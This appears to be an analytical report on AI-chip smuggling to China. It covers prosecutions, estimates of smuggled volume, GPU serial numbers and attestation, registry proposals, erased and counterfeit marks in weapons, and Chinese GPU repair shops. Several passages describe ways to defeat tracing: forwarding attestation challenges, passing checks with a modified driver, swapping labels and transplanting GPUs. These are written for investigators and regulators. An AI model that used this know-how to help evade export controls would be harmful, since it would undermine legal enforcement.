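The guilty plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but Liaw's part in it remains in dispute. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Sun could be an important witness then, but has an interest in telling prosecutors what they want to hear. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the individuals had deceived the company, and the company said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Under the new indictment, prosecutors must also prove the link to Megaspeed, which the U.S. Department of Justice added along with Shao in December.

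### Where the trails began

*Tips* contributed to at least two of the investigations. Singapore's began with an anonymous tip, and information from an unidentified person led American agents to the New Jersey warehouse. The Houston investigation may have begun before that second tip, because BIS had stopped Hsu's boards in Atlanta three months earlier. Grunewald supports a bill in Congress that would encourage people to report export violations, and thinks BIS should be able to pay them a share of the penalty. This is promising because many people take part in these schemes, with at least 20 in the relabelling chat alone.

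Shipping and payment records provided much of the evidence, even when the first lead came from elsewhere. The Justice Department alleges that ALX Solutions exported chips without licences from October 2022, the month of the first broad controls, to July 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators tracked more than 20 shipments, along with payments. Comparing the two kinds of record can expose a false declaration, such as one that names a buyer in Malaysia when the money came from China.

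Messages can show whether the sellers knew where the goods were going, which neither kind of record shows. In another American case, prosecutors accuse Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of conspiring to smuggle chips. Fortune (2026) quotes Zheng's reply, now in the court record, to a text that referred to China: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Zheng allegedly added that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

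The absence of cases that began in China reflects investigators' limited access more than the value of evidence found there. American agents cannot search Chinese data centres. Some cases may also have begun with a tip from somebody who had seen smuggled machines in China, since prosecutors have reasons to conceal their sources. The chips are not well hidden there. A New York Times reporter found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell them in 2024, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors.

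Tracing hardware found in China could have worked well in the two largest American conspiracies to reach a guilty plea. If an investigator had found one of Hsu's boards in Shenzhen with its serial number intact, Nvidia could have named Lenovo as the buyer, and Lenovo could have named Hao Global. Bank records would have led from there to Fortune Global. A trace of one of Company-1's servers would have led to a customer who claimed to still have the machine. If inspectors had recorded the same serial number in Company-1's warehouse, the contradiction would have exposed the dummies.

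### Estimating the total

Prosecutions cover only the schemes that were detected. Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025 by running simulations that draw many random values for each uncertain quantity. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the median and most of it at the upper end.

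The first of Epoch AI's two methods starts from diversion, the point at which chips leave the lawful supply chain. In simplified form,

*S* = *A* × *q* / *d*

where *A* is the capacity that prosecutors and journalists allege was diverted or missing, *q* is the share of it that really reached China, and *d* is the share of all smuggling that anyone detected. *A* is about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central value for *d* is about 25%, and its median for *S* by this method is 530,000. Together these imply that the model counts around 132,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents as having arrived, slightly less than half. Epoch AI discounts the allegations because some may be false and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere.

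Epoch AI's detection rate is a judgement informed by research on the detection of tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The upper limit of its wide range is 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. If 132,000 H100-equivalents are known to have arrived, the total is 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, 220,000 at 60% and 165,000 at 80%.

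Two cases on the list, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the alleged capacity, so a successful defence in either could lower the estimate considerably. Cases that have emerged since the estimate appeared in April 2026 could raise it. At $30,000 per chip, Lui's servers would have contained about 10,000 chips. If the servers left before the end of 2025, they were part of the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI was trying to estimate.

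The second method starts from resale, the market in which Chinese customers buy smuggled chips. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then divides by the share of smuggled chips that pass through such vendors. Epoch AI's mid-range estimates for 2024 are about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, and Epoch assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through them. This gives 75 × 1,600 / 0.82, or about 146,000 chips. The full model's median for both years together is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

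Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion method. The average has a narrower range than either method alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Both methods could miss the same chips, such as those a large Chinese company imports for itself through its own front company.

### Other estimates

Grunewald and Tim Fist made an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended it to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

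| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI and CNAS give fairly close estimates of the number of chips smuggled, but Epoch AI's capacity figures are higher because it assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It estimates that H100s and H200s made up about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024, against 67% for CNAS, with older A100s making up much of the rest. The Super Micro indictment and reporting from the Chinese market both support Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

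The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and sales in 2024 from CNAS. The CNAS estimate is also wide, with a 90% interval from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips. All three support the conclusion that smuggling is far larger than the cases that have produced guilty pleas, but none is precise enough to show whether it is twice or ten times as large as what investigators have found.

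### Nvidia's position

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted the company's AI chips. Singapore had by then charged three people with deceiving server suppliers. The Daily Signal reports that after the American arrests of March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Huang's statement when she and Senator Jim Banks called for a freeze on Nvidia's export licences.

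Nvidia has also argued that smuggling cannot have much effect. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. The argument is reasonable for a scheme of Hsu's size. Running continuously, 1,776 H100s would take about two years to supply the 31 million hours of H100 time that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The policy analyst Lennart Heim also thinks such schemes are too small for frontier development, but says they could supply research institutes or military users.

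The argument is much weaker for Super Micro. Epoch AI estimates that the servers sold to Company-1 had the capacity of about 141,000 H100s. If they all worked together at the efficiency Meta achieved, they could supply the same 31 million hours in a little over nine days. This is an upper limit, because the servers probably went to many customers. However, Super Micro had built them as complete machines, so nobody had to assemble them.

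Huang changed position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, telling senators that, regretfully, he did think people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

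Huang attributed the smuggling to a "very complicated" supply chain (*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, The Straits Times, 2026). His description fits the many chips handled by small resellers and brokers. But in the Houston and Super Micro cases, only one company, a well-known server builder, stood between Nvidia and the company that allegedly passed the machines on.

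## Identifiers on AI chips and servers, and the records behind them

An investigator needs an identifier that appears in somebody's sales records, even when the supply chain is as short as in the Houston and Super Micro cases. An AI server has dozens of identifying numbers and marks, but several companies assign them, and only some are likely to be on record.

### From the carton to the chip

The table lists the identifiers of a server with eight Nvidia accelerators, from the outside in. Each accelerator sits on its own small circuit board, called a *module*, which plugs into the baseboard.

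| Identifier | Who assigns it | Unique to one item? | Power needed to read it? | Whose records could lead to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | Server builder or seller | Usually, but only to the box | No | Builder, distributor, carrier |
| Chassis serial number | Server builder | Yes, among that builder's products | No | Builder, distributor, reseller |
| Baseboard serial number | Nvidia | Yes | No, if the label is visible | Nvidia, builder |
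| Module serial number | Nvidia | Yes, to the board | No | Nvidia, builder |
| Marks on the GPU package | Nvidia and its contractors | Usually only to a model and batch | No, but the heatsink must come off | Nvidia |
| Marks on the memory stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Usually only to a batch | No, but the package must come apart | Memory maker, which doesn't know the user |
| Network card's serial number and address | Card maker | Yes | No | Card maker, builder |
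| Management controller's parts list | Copied from the parts | As unique as the numbers in it | Yes | Builder, operator |
| Serial number shown in software | Nvidia | Same as the module's number | Yes | Nvidia, builder |
| Universal identifier (UUID) | Nvidia | Yes, to one GPU | Yes | Nvidia |
| Secret key and its certificate | Nvidia | Yes, to one GPU | Yes | Nvidia |

The module's serial number is the best starting point for a trace. According to a guide by NVIDIA (2023), every Nvidia GPU has this number on a visible label with a bar code, including the A800 and H800, which the company designed for China. On a running server, an administrator can display it with Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi. NVIDIA's manual for the tool says the number is globally unique, unchangeable and the same as the printed one, so an inspector can detect some swapped labels by comparing the two.

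The serial number is unique to a board, and according to the manual, GPUs on the same board may share it. If both GPUs in a two-GPU product such as the GB300 report the same number, an inspector who counts serial numbers will find only half the GPUs. Each GPU has its own UUID, which avoids this problem, but the UUID isn't printed on any label, so nobody can read it from an unplugged module.

The *management controller* is a small, separate computer inside a server that lets administrators check and restart the server remotely. On Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, it can list the GPUs' serial numbers on a web page, but some servers have no management controller, and some controllers can't read these numbers. Nvidia's guide also gives sample records with a part number, serial number and production date for each board. In the samples, the baseboard and a GPU module have the same serial number, and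 the chassis number is blank. The sample data are probably only illustrative, but real records may have similar errors, so an investigator should compare the records with the labels before sending a trace request.

Nvidia's guide doesn't cover the marks on the GPU package or the memory, so the table's entries for them describe common industry practice. These marks usually give a model, a date and a batch, like the marks on a missile's chips. They can help establish when the module was made, but they are little use for finding its buyer. For example, a memory maker sells the stacks to Nvidia or one of Nvidia's contractors and has no reason to know where the finished module went.

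Network cards are more useful because they are separate products with their own sales records. NVIDIA's *Finding the GUID/MAC and Serial Number on the Adapter Card* explains that the label gives a serial number and a network address, whose type depends on the network. The address may also appear in the logs of the server's network. Investigators who obtain a data centre's logs but not its machines could ask the maker who bought the card with that address.

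The manual for nvidia-smi also lists a running total of how long the GPU's driver (the software that operates the GPU) has been active. Investigators could use this total to check an owner's story, though not to identify a buyer. If modules have sat in a warehouse since delivery, as Megaspeed's missing hardware may have, their totals should be very low.

### How attestation works

Labels and displayed serial numbers can be faked, because anyone can print a label and the operator controls the software that displays the serial number. Every H100 also has a secret key inside it, which is much harder to copy. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.

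Nvidia builds a secret *device identity key* into the hardware and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these features, describes the procedure in detail. In outline:

1. The inspector's computer generates a *nonce*, a random number for one use only, and sends it to the GPU as a challenge.
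2. The computer collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. They form a chain in which each certificate vouches for the next, starting from Nvidia's root certificate. The computer uses its own copy of the root certificate in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
3. The computer asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
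4. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce and 64 *measurements*, which are short digital fingerprints of its built-in software and settings. It signs with a second key, derived partly from its built-in secret, and the device identity key vouches for this second key.
5. The computer checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.

If *k* is the secret signing key, *n* the nonce and *m* the measurements, the GPU's reply contains

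*s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*)

where ‖ means that the two are joined into one message. The public key will confirm *s* only for that exact *n* and *m*. A recording of an earlier reply fails the check because it contains an old nonce.

A successful check proves that a genuine Nvidia GPU with a particular key has just responded, and that its built-in software is a version Nvidia recognises. It does not identify the buyer or owner. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything in a verified report. The entries include the model, software versions, certificate status and a device identifier, but no owner or location.

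The GPU that answers may not be in the room, because an operator with a rack of dummy servers could forward the challenge over a network to a genuine GPU in another country. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) confirms that Nvidia's method does not establish where a machine physically is. An inspector can reduce this risk by connecting directly to the hardware or by measuring how quickly the reply arrives, as some location checks do. Attestation also can't detect a GPU that the operator has left unplugged.

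The same paper notes that users have to trust Nvidia's keys. Anyone who controlled the key behind the root certificate could issue certificates for GPUs that do not exist. American export officials may accept this, but Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre under an international agreement would be relying on an American company's word.

The list in *GPU Claims* does not include the printed serial number, which is the number sellers are most likely to have recorded. The inspector could read it with nvidia-smi, but that tool relies on the driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports loading a modified driver and still passing the check. A reply explains that Nvidia's attestation does not check this driver directly. A dishonest operator might therefore pass attestation with a genuine GPU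 while nvidia-smi shows another GPU's serial number. To rule this out, the inspector would have to ask Nvidia which serial number it gave to the GPU with that key.

### Tracing one module to its first buyer

If investigators obtain one H100 module from a dealer in Shenzhen, without the server it came from, Nvidia may not be able to tell them who first bought that server. It may know only its *direct customer*, the company to which it sold the module. That name may narrow the search very little, because a single direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2026, according to *Segment Information* in its filing for that year.

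Investigators have to link records from several companies, using one number to look up the next at each step. The companies do not publish how they organise these records, so the table shows what each company would need to have logged.

| Record | Number the investigators have | What they learn | What would stop the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's certificate records | Device identifier from attestation | The serial number Nvidia gave this GPU | The module is too damaged to run and its label is missing |
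| Nvidia's shipping records | Module serial number | The baseboard, the direct customer and the date | Nvidia logged only quantities |
| Server builder's assembly records | Baseboard serial number | The chassis serial number | The builder did not log which board went into which server |
| Server builder's sales records | Chassis serial number | The first buyer | The invoice lists ten servers but no serial numbers |
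| Distributor's or reseller's sales records | Chassis serial number | The first user | The seller has no record or does not answer |

If the label is genuine, the investigators can skip the certificate records. They should still run the module in a test server if they can, because a false number could lead them to an innocent company.

The assembly record is the record most likely to have no substitute. Nvidia has the boards' serial numbers and a distributor has the servers', so the server builder may be the only company that has both. The builder could easily keep this record by saving the management controller's parts list during the final factory test. If it did not, investigators might know only that the module came from a delivery of 1,000 baseboards, which the builder turned into servers for ten customers. If the largest customer bought 400 of those servers, there is a 40% chance that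 it bought the one containing the module. BIS could try to narrow the list of customers with export filings, which give quantities and end users.

With the whole server, the investigators could go directly from the chassis label to the builder's sales records. They could also compare all eight modules with the assembly record. If two don't match, somebody has probably replaced them. A replacement module is harder to trace because it was never in the original assembly record, but a repair can also lead investigators to the server's user more directly, since somebody had to send the user the new module.

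Baseboards sold without servers have no chassis number, so tracing them requires a record of the board's own number. In the Houston case, Hsu bought such boards from Lenovo, which could have traced one to Hao Global only if it had logged that number with the sale.

Auditors could also use the records to trace chips forward from export, before any go missing. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check in which an auditor follows a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping papers and the receiving data centre's intake records. They rate its effectiveness as low on its own, because smugglers can forge documents, and expect it to work mainly against people of low to moderate sophistication. The check would still show which companies fail to record serial numbers, so regulators could correct that before investigators need the records.

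### Proposals for a chip registry

A registry would replace this search through several companies' files with a search of one database. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that makers register every high-performance AI chip when they make it. A tamper-resistant central database would hold the chip's serial number, past and present owners, declared use and every transfer. Customs officers would check shipments against the database and seize undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) includes a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction. It likens the registry to nuclear material accounting, in which operators report what they receive, ship and lose, and inspectors check those reports against the stock.

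Such a registry would improve on the stock reconciliation that Bloomberg attempted for Megaspeed, because inspectors could compare individual serial numbers. If a data centre has 1,000 registered modules and an inspector finds 990, 20 of which are registered to someone else, then 30 of the data centre's own modules are missing. A count alone would put the shortfall at ten.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes holding the last registered holder responsible for a diverted chip. Each company would then have a reason to check its buyer and report the sale promptly. The rule is weakest against shell companies like Hao Global, which have little to lose from a fine. To address this, a registry could require approval of a new holder before a large transfer, or a deposit from companies without a track record, though either would slow down honest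 sales.

### Random audits, cost and destruction

Belfield argues that auditors would not need to inspect every chip, because a data centre capable of training a frontier model needs so many of them. The arithmetic supports this. If a fraction *p* of all registered chips is missing and auditors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random, the probability that they pick at least one missing chip is approximately

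*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the registry lists four million chips and somebody has diverted 16,000, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1. Then *p* is 0.4%, and 750 checks give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If each check required a separate $10,000 visit, the audit would cost $7.5 million, less than 0.01% of the $120 billion that four million chips would cost at $30,000 each. But if only the 480 GPUs on Hsu's first 60 boards were missing, the same audit would have a 9% chance of picking at least one.

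Errors in the registry are a bigger problem than the number of visits. If 1% of its entries are wrong because somebody mistyped a number or forgot to report a move, the 750 checks would find only about three diverted chips and raise seven or eight false alarms. Auditors would have to investigate every case, and a smuggler could blame a missing chip on poor record-keeping. Spending more on accurate entries would therefore be worthwhile, for instance by having both parties scan the bar codes at each transfer.

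Owners would also have to record when they destroy a chip, so that a company could not pass off a diverted one as scrap. Some owners would be tempted to report false destructions to remove chips from the registry, so an auditor should witness at least a random sample of destructions. If a chip still works, the auditor could first run attestation to confirm that the module is the registered one.

### Confidentiality

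A complete registry would reveal how much computing capacity each company has, where it is and who supplied it. Competitors would want this information, and so would anyone planning to attack or rob a data centre. Governments have similar reasons to keep the hardware of their armies and intelligence agencies out of a shared database.

Storing only a *hash* of each serial number, a scrambled version that nobody can directly reverse, would give little protection by itself. The serial numbers in Nvidia's guide have 13 digits, so there are at most ten trillion possibilities, and a computer that tried ten billion a second would get through them all in about 17 minutes. A safer option would be to keep the data with a trusted body that answers narrow questions. An investigator could submit the serial number of a seized module and learn only its last registered holder, and the trusted body could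 log each query to discourage searches for commercial secrets.

### Older chips and the American bill

Chips sold before a registry begins would be missing from it unless their owners registered them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry would be especially effective against training runs split among several sites, because such runs are less efficient and need more hardware. But it warns that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of chip. Someone could add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and exceed a limit on computing capacity without the regulator's knowledge.

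Governments could give owners a period in which to declare old chips without penalty. Honest companies would probably comply, but buyers of smuggled chips would have to admit to having them. If makers registered all new chips, unregistered chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. If that capacity doubled every year, the original chips would make up an eighth of it after three years, and less as they wore out. They could still be important in a single country, as Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China suggests.

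The US Congress has considered a more limited record. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Chip Security Act that Michigan congressman Huizenga proposed in June, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported AI chip's location and current end user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chip. But it would not have to create the record, and the amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States.

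That exemption would leave a serious gap. Lenovo sold Hsu's boards to a company in Houston, so they would not have been recorded at the time of sale, and Hsu was unlikely to report the illegal export that would have required recording them. A record that began at manufacture would at least have listed Hao Global as the holder.

The semiconductor industry's American trade association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that tracking is feasible, though not in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The dispute is mainly about chips that signal their location. A registry of owners needs no new technology in the chip, because Nvidia already gives each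 module a serial number. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The final text may differ from Huizenga's version.

### Makers outside the registry

Huawei designs its own AI accelerators and sells them mainly in China, so it has little reason under American law to register them. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American companies while enough competing foreign chips were available outside the rules.

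Huawei's absence from the registry does little harm to export control enforcement, because investigators want to know where American chips went. It would be a fundamental problem under an agreement to limit AI development, because China could accurately register every Nvidia chip in the country and still exceed its limit with Huawei chips. The registry would have to include Huawei, and inspectors would need access to the factories that make its chips, or at least a reliable estimate of their output. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on chip manufacturing staying concentrated in a few places, and that this concentration is coming to an end. Each new manufacturer of advanced chips would also have to agree to register them.

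## Removed marks, swapped labels and reworked boards

Investigators use the number marked on a part to find the record of its sale. Weapon builders, sellers of counterfeit chips and smugglers have all removed or replaced such numbers. Investigators can often still identify an altered part, but they may have lost the only link to its buyer.

### Erased marks in drones

Examiners at the Kyiv Scientific Research Institute of Forensic Expertise, a Ukrainian laboratory that studies weapon wreckage, have found chips with their marks removed in Iranian-designed and Russian drones. In *Mechanical and laser erasure*, Podkidyshev reports two methods described by the institute's director, Oleksandr Ruvin. Marks on chips in the Shahed 136's navigation and control systems had been physically removed, while those in the Supercam S350, a Russian reconnaissance drone, had been erased with a laser, which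 is more delicate work. Podolyak reports in *Chips were found in a Russian reconnaissance drone with laser-erasable markings* that in one reconnaissance drone only a few chips in the video unit had lost their marks.

Ruvin takes this selectiveness as a sign that the chips are critical and that Russia cannot replace them. *Ukraine's forensics experts trace foreign origins of Russian arms*, an AFP report, quotes one of the institute's examiners, Oleksiy, who asks what difference it makes to wipe a few microchips when there are thousands. Oleksiy is right that wiping a few does little to hide Russia's dependence on foreign electronics, because the remaining chips are enough evidence of it. But the marks on other components do not show who supplied a guidance processor whose own marks have been removed.

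A mark may be unreadable even though nobody erased it. DW reports that the model and batch numbers on German transistors in Geran drones, Russia's version of the Shahed, are visible only under a microscope. Fire and impact also remove marks, so an examiner should look for scratches or laser traces before concluding that someone removed a mark deliberately.

### Identifying a part without its marks

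An examiner can narrow down the identity of an unmarked chip in several steps, starting with those that do no damage:

1. The shape of the package and the number and spacing of its pins rule out most products, though thousands of different chips may share a common package.
2. The chip's position in the circuit shows what it does. If its pins connect to an antenna, a clock and a processor, it is probably a radio or navigation receiver, and the examiner can compare the pin layout with manufacturers' data sheets.
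3. The same circuit board from another wreck may contain a chip that still has its marks. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found in 2022 that Russian industry used identical sets of components in several different missiles, so this comparison is often possible.
4. An X-ray shows the size of the silicon inside and how it connects to the pins, which the examiner can compare with a known genuine chip.
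5. If the examiner opens the package, a microscope may reveal a company name or design code on the silicon itself. This destroys the part, so the examiner should photograph it first and keep a second example if there is one.

The third step is hard for a weapon builder to defeat, because the builder has to erase the marks every time. If workers erase a fraction *e* of the marks on one type of chip, the chance that at least one mark survives in *n* recovered drones is

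*P* = 1 − *e*ⁿ

With 90% erased and 20 drones recovered, the chance is 88%.

None of these steps normally recovers the date code or lot number. The code on the silicon is part of the design, so every chip of that model has the same one. The examiner can use that code to tell the manufacturer which product the chip is, but the manufacturer may have sold millions of them. Some processors also store a unique number electronically. Sanding the surface does not affect this number, but it can be read only if the chip still works.

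A number stamped into metal is easier to recover after removal than one marked on plastic. Stamping compresses the metal beneath each digit, so a laboratory can sometimes make filed-off digits visible again by polishing the surface and etching it with acid. A recovered number can be decisive, as it was when the UN panel on Yemen traced a German drone engine to Athens and Iran.

### How CAR identified the Shahed's engine maker

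Investigators had suspected for years that the Iranian company Oje Parvaz Mado Nafar (Mado) made the engines of the drones that struck Saudi Arabia in 2019 and Ukraine in 2022. They lacked unique marks to prove it, according to *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker* (2023) by Conflict Armament Research (CAR). Between November 2022 and March 2023, CAR examined components from 20 Iranian drones and munitions in Ukraine, about half of them Shahed 136s. CNN (2023) reports that some drone components were missing their original serial numbers, apparently because somebody wanted to hide their origin.

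Whoever removed the numbers overlooked the spark plug caps, and CAR found Mado's name on the caps of two engines. It also found labels on the cables that probably referred to the MD-550, a Mado model, and eight-digit serial numbers beginning with 100 on parts of the engines. The National's *Iranian engine maker conclusively linked to drones hitting Ukraine* (2023) adds that the same pattern had appeared on missiles fired at Abu Dhabi in January 2022, and that a similar number had appeared on missile parts that Britain seized on their way to Yemen.

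Investigators had previously been "confident, but not certain", but CAR called this result conclusive. A spark plug cap alone is weak evidence, because another engine maker could have bought caps from Mado. The cable labels and number pattern make that explanation unlikely.

CAR said the erasures had still prevented investigators from identifying the networks that supplied key components to Iran. CAR had identified the engine's manufacturer, which was already under EU, UK and US sanctions, but not the sellers who supplied Iran with the parts with missing numbers.

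### Counterfeit marks

A counterfeit mark can mislead an investigator more than a missing one, because it leads to an innocent company. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has confirmed with the companies named on some electronic parts that the parts were counterfeit, and it checks suspect guns in the same way. The Turkish manufacturer Girsan, for example, told CAR that it had made one of two pistols bearing its name and that the other was an unlicensed copy. CAR says about 2% of the weapons it traces are counterfeit, though the share among electronic components may be quite different.

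The British defence institute RUSI instead assumed that most of the foreign-branded parts it examined in Russian weapons were genuine, because Russia has long sought out leading foreign technology and internal Russian assessments showed a critical dependence on certain foreign manufacturers. The assumption is sensible for judging that dependence but not enough for tracing a particular chip, which could be counterfeit.

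Some false marks contain obvious mistakes. *Typo in word 'Netherlands' links Iran to illegal arms shipments* (Stickings, 2023) describes missile parts that the Royal Navy seized from smugglers' boats in early 2022. A circuit board in a cruise missile's engine was labelled as coming from "The Nether1ands", with a 1 in place of the letter l, and another part had "verslon" for "version". British officials believed that Iran was trying to pass the board off as Dutch. The misspelling is good evidence that the board is not Dutch, but Iran might have bought it from a counterfeiter without knowing it was fake.

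The same cargo contained better evidence of a link to Iran, in the controller of a small drone. The drone was a Chinese model that anyone could buy, so its brand did not point to Iran, but the controller still held encrypted flight records. Janes reports that these showed 22 test flights at a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in western Tehran.

### Tests for re-marked electronics

Counterfeiters often take old chips from scrap, sand off the marks and print new ones so they can sell the chips as newer or better models. Aerospace and defence companies have developed tests for such parts, and industry standards such as SAE's AS6171 describe how to perform them.

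| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection under a microscope | Sanding marks, a second layer of coating, wrong lettering | Careful work, or a genuine variation the examiner hasn't seen |
| Wiping with solvent | Ink or coating that comes off | Laser marks and resistant coatings |
| X-ray | Silicon of the wrong size, broken or misplaced wires | A re-marked chip of the same design |
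| X-ray fluorescence, which identifies metals | Lead in a part sold as lead-free | A fake made with the expected metals |
| Opening the package | Another company's silicon | Genuine silicon with a false date or speed rating |
| Electrical testing | A chip that doesn't perform as specified | A used chip that still works |

In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported on 16 military-grade parts it had bought online. It had asked sellers for rare parts, parts with impossibly late date codes and parts whose numbers did not exist. None of the 16 was legitimate. The result shows that some sellers print whatever date the customer wants, but it is weak evidence of how common counterfeits are, because the office designed its requests to attract dishonest sellers.

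These tests have no single error rate, because the result depends on the part, the quality of the forgery and the examiner. If counterfeits are rare, most of the parts that even a good test flags can be genuine. Suppose that 20 parts in 1,000 are counterfeit, and that a test catches 95% of counterfeits but wrongly flags 5% of genuine parts. It will flag 19 counterfeits and 49 genuine parts, so only 28% of the flagged parts are counterfeit. If the examiner runs a second, independent test of the same quality on the flagged parts, 88% of those that fail both are counterfeit. The manufacturer's opinion is valuable partly because the manufacturer can use information that these tests don't, such as whether it ever issued that lot number.

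### GPU repair in China

AI hardware in China can lose its original parts through ordinary repairs. Nvidia can't legally repair restricted products there, and other companies have taken over the work. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen specialist firms that mostly fix H100s and A100s, which is legal in China. They diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, and another can handle up to 200. The larger firm has a test room with space for 256 servers and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU.

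If a dozen firms averaged 350 repairs a month, they would carry out about 50,000 a year. Reuters' sources said a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so this rate would imply roughly 100,000 to 250,000 GPUs in use. The two firms may be larger than average, and some of the GPUs will have reached China before the controls. Still, tens of thousands of GPUs a year may be passing through workshops that can replace their parts.

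Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes shops that salvage chips from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand to have more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One technician did not consider it very difficult to remove a GPU from its board and *reball* it, which means replacing the tiny solder balls that connect it to a board. Adding memory is practical on gaming cards, where the memory chips sit around the GPU. An H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so the two normally move together.

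Gamers Nexus also interviewed a Chinese national in the United States who bought graphics cards, removed the GPUs and shipped only those to Chinese companies, in violation of US export law. If an investigator later found one of those GPUs in Shenzhen, it would be on a board with no connection to the original American sale.

Salvage has probably become more attractive since then. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were repurposing gaming GPUs.

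### Which identifiers survive

How an alteration affects a trace depends on what was relabelled or moved. Relabelling a box, as with the SANDKYAN cartons, leaves its contents unchanged, so an inspector can detect the false label by opening the box or noticing that it is too heavy for "adapters". Swapping labels between two servers leaves both machines intact but misidentifies each one. Moving a module to another server leaves every label genuine but pairs the module with the wrong server. Moving a GPU to another board separates it from the number that sellers are most likely to have recorded.

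In this table, "yes" means that the identifier still belongs to the GPU the investigator has found.

| Identifier | Box relabelled | Server's label swapped | Module moved to another server | GPU moved to another board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chassis label | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chassis number in the management controller | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Baseboard serial number | Yes | Yes | No | No |
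| Module label | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serial number shown in software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Universal identifier (UUID) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Marks on the GPU package (batch only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "probably" entries are based on the assumption that a board's number is stored on the board and a GPU's number in the GPU. If so, investigators could detect a transplanted GPU because Nvidia's records would link its key to a different serial number from the one on the module. An X-ray of the solder joints, or traces of heat and cleaning fluid on the board, could confirm that someone had replaced the chip.

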